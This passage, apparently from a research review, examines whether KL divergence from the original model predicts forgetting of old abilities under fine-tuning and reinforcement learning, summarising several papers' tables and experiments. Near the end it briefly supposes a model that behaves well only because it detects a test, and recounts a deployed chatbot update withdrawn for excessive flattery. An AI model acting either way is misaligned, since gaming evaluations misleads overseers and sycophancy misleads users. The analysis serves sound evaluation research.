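| Weights, L2 distance weighted by their effect on outputs | 58% |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 56% |
| Hidden activations, L2 distance | 55% |
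| Weights, L1 distance | 34% |

Longer training and higher learning rates tend to increase both KL and forgetting, so some of the fit is unsurprising. But they also tend to increase the distances between weights and between activations, and those distances predicted forgetting much less well.

To test whether KL itself matters, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training labels. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. It could become perfectly accurate by always answering "0", with a KL(new ‖ old) of ln(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats. Spreading its answers equally over the five even digits would also make it perfectly accurate, with a KL of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.1 nats. The researchers calculated the closest fully correct labels for each image and trained the network on them. It forgot even less than it did under reinforcement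 learning.

The paper uses KL(old ‖ new) for this calculation. The old network gave wrong labels some probability, so this divergence is infinite for any labelling that is always correct. Keeping the correct labels in their old proportions is still the natural solution for either direction of KL. The test is the best evidence that closeness in KL protects old abilities, though it covers only a tiny network and two kinds of image.

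Reinforcement learning tends towards a similar solution because it learns from the model's own responses. If a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the always-correct policy closest to the original model drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest such policy that the network can represent, under assumptions that real neural networks do not strictly meet.

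An experiment on the chemistry questions supports this explanation. A model that learned only from its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from other sources behaved more like supervised fine-tuning.

### Weaker and reversed correlations

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the link between forgetting and KL was weaker. The table gives results for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each model learned one of three tasks through supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers, supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, or reinforcement learning. "Drop" is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, and KL is again KL(old ‖ new)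 on the new task.

| Model and training | Instructions: KL | Instructions: drop | Knowledge: KL | Knowledge: drop | Arithmetic: KL | Arithmetic: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, own answers | 52.4 | 6.9 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Llama, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, own answers | 25.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
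| Qwen, larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and drop is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between the reinforcement learning results and the other results. Among the 12 supervised results, the correlation is only 0.37. In four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the model with the larger KL forgot less. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so small differences may be noise.

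The relation was even less consistent when the new material was a set of documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned models on invented news stories or biomedical texts and correlated KL on that material with losses in mathematics and instruction following. Across two models, five of the eight correlations were positive and three were negative, ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. But each correlation rests on six runs and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so these results neither confirm nor refute the KL relation.

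They show more clearly that models lose some abilities much more readily than others. After fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 49.9% to 24.5% in mathematics and from 80.7% to 65.8% in following instructions, but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on a broad reasoning test. The largest losses were in abilities the model had gained late, in the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. Across four models, the correlation between an ability's gain in that stage and its later loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.98. You can't tell from a single KL figure for the new documents which abilities a model has lost.

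Even where KL predicts forgetting, lowering KL with a penalty may not reduce forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning, forgetting stayed about the same in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning on the news stories. The penalty preserved almost all of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 24.5% to 27.6%.

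*CRAFT* (2026) gives less weight to updates with a large KL when it merges them into its model, so the updates that had moved furthest had the least influence on the final result. This weighting can explain the paper's apparent counterexample, in which forgetting fell as KL rose while the model learned a series of 11 tasks (rank correlation −0.65).

### KL on the old tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on new prompts to predict behaviour on old ones. No theorem guarantees that this works, because a limit on average KL covers only the measured prompts. KL on the old task's prompts is much more directly connected to forgetting.

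*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that forgetting can even equal KL divergence, if forgetting is measured as the rise in loss on the old task. Suppose the old model has learned that task so well that its probabilities match how often each answer is correct. A model's loss is the average of −ln(probability) over correct answers, so the rise in loss from the old model to the new one is the average of ln(old probability / new probability), which is KL(old ‖ new).

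In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use Pinsker's inequality to bound the loss of accuracy on an old task. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of whole responses on that task. They argue that KL on a new task can stand in for KL on the old one only when the two tasks are similar enough.

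Their experiments used vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned five visual reasoning tasks in a row through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy averaged 59.3% when they tested each task right after training on it, but 48.5% when they retested all five at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%. Across three model sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning but did not always improve final accuracy.

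Luo and colleagues then tried to limit change on the earlier tasks, without storing their data, by penalising movement in the weights that had moved most during those tasks. They expected old behaviour to be most sensitive to these weights. This method averaged 69.7% straight after training and 67.3% at the end. The strongest competing reinforcement learning method fell from 70.1% to 55.9%, and its KL divergence on the earlier tasks was much larger. The comparison suggests that KL on the old tasks is a better guide, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

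Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting in text-only models. *CFA* (2026) reports much less forgetting in four of them than in vision-language models, where the average can hide severe losses on a few tasks.

A large KL on old tasks does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and then continued training it with reinforcement learning. On tests of the old abilities, the final model had a larger KL(old ‖ new) than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, but it had forgotten less.

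This is compatible with the upper bound, since a change in wording can increase KL without lowering a score. Rojas Nunez and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits. The final model's circuit kept about 68% of the original circuit's attention heads (components that move information between tokens), compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone. But the researchers identified these circuits using chemistry questions, so the figures give little direct evidence about the older abilities.

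Losses also depend on how similar a test is to the training task, but they don't always grow with distance. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns to match, token by token, the predictions it makes when given extra information such as a worked solution. They used embeddings to estimate each test's distance from the training task. Scores mostly improved on the closest and most distant tests, and the largest losses were on tests in between. For instance, after training on mathematics, one model's score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% on a competition test but fell from 81.6% to 74.5% on logic puzzles.

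Their results also show that learning from a model's own responses doesn't always prevent forgetting. When a model learned four subjects in a row by self-distillation, its mathematics score fell back from 56.4% to 34.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning preserved abilities better. Wang and colleagues prove that matching the better-informed predictions generally moves a model further in KL than is needed to reach the same success rate. They predict extra forgetting as a result, citing Shenfeld and colleagues' relation. But they measured changes in weights and embeddings rather than KL, so they did not test that relation.

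### A few decisive tokens

An average KL can also hide how unevenly a model has changed within a response. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen 2.5 32B with versions trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL from the midpoint of their two output distributions. This measure is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

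On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, a model trained with DAPO had almost the same next-token probabilities as the original model at more than 83% of positions, even though DAPO has no KL penalty. With SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe, the share exceeded 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end, but individual responses varied widely.

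The researchers then tested whether the few changed positions mattered:

1. One model writes a response, while the software also computes the other model's next-token probabilities.
2. Wherever the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the other model chooses the next token.
3. After a set number of these interventions, the first model finishes the response alone.

The table shows how many tokens per response had to change to bring the original model up to about the trained model's accuracy, or the trained model down to about the original's. It leaves out interventions where both models chose the same token.

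| Problems and recipe | Trained model's tokens added | Original model's accuracy | Original model's tokens added | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
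| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew. Even a few early swaps had an effect, because they altered the text the first model continued from. The software swapped tokens at the positions where the models disagreed most, so the swapped tokens were not a random sample.

Most of the substitutions that ruined the trained model's answers looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. Where the trained and original models differed strongly, the trained model's preferred token was still among the original's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

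A developer who read the changed tokens would therefore learn little about their consequences. The experiments measured only correct answers in mathematics, but they show that a few ordinary-looking token choices can determine whether a whole response succeeds.

### Answers that flip

Developers often compress a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and check that its benchmark scores stay the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that many answers can change even when the scores do not, because some go from right to wrong and a similar number go from wrong to right. If 50 answers out of 1,000 flip in each direction, accuracy is unchanged, but a user would get a different result on 10% of the questions.

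They found that KL divergence from the original model correlated well with the number of flips, and they recommend reporting both, since KL captures changes that cancel out in an accuracy score. The correlation may be stronger for compression than for reward training, because compression errors come from rounding and similar approximations, whereas reward training selects whichever changes raise the reward, including rare ones that add little to the KL.

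### From benchmarks to deployed models

A correlation describes the typical model in a sample, so it can't rule out exceptions. Averaging benchmark scores makes exceptions harder to see. Chen and colleagues averaged the drop over five other tasks, two of which tested safety. A model that lost 25 points on one safety test and nothing elsewhere would show an average drop of five points, which is smaller than the average drop for several of the supervised models in their table.

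Most of the benchmarks test knowledge and skill, which can stay intact when a model's values change. In the earlier experiment, for example, fine-tuning on harmful requests damaged only safety. Intentions are even harder to measure. If two models gave identical probabilities on every test prompt, the KL divergence between them on those prompts would be zero, even if one behaved well only because it detected the test.

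These experiments all used research models, so they don't show how KL relates to behaviour in a product. A KL measurement would have been informative in one real case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI, automated evaluations and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

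The account doesn't report the KL divergence between the withdrawn version and its predecessor, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unusually large. OpenAI had both models and could have measured the divergence on ordinary conversations. To interpret the result, it would also have needed the same measurement for earlier updates that didn't cause this problem.
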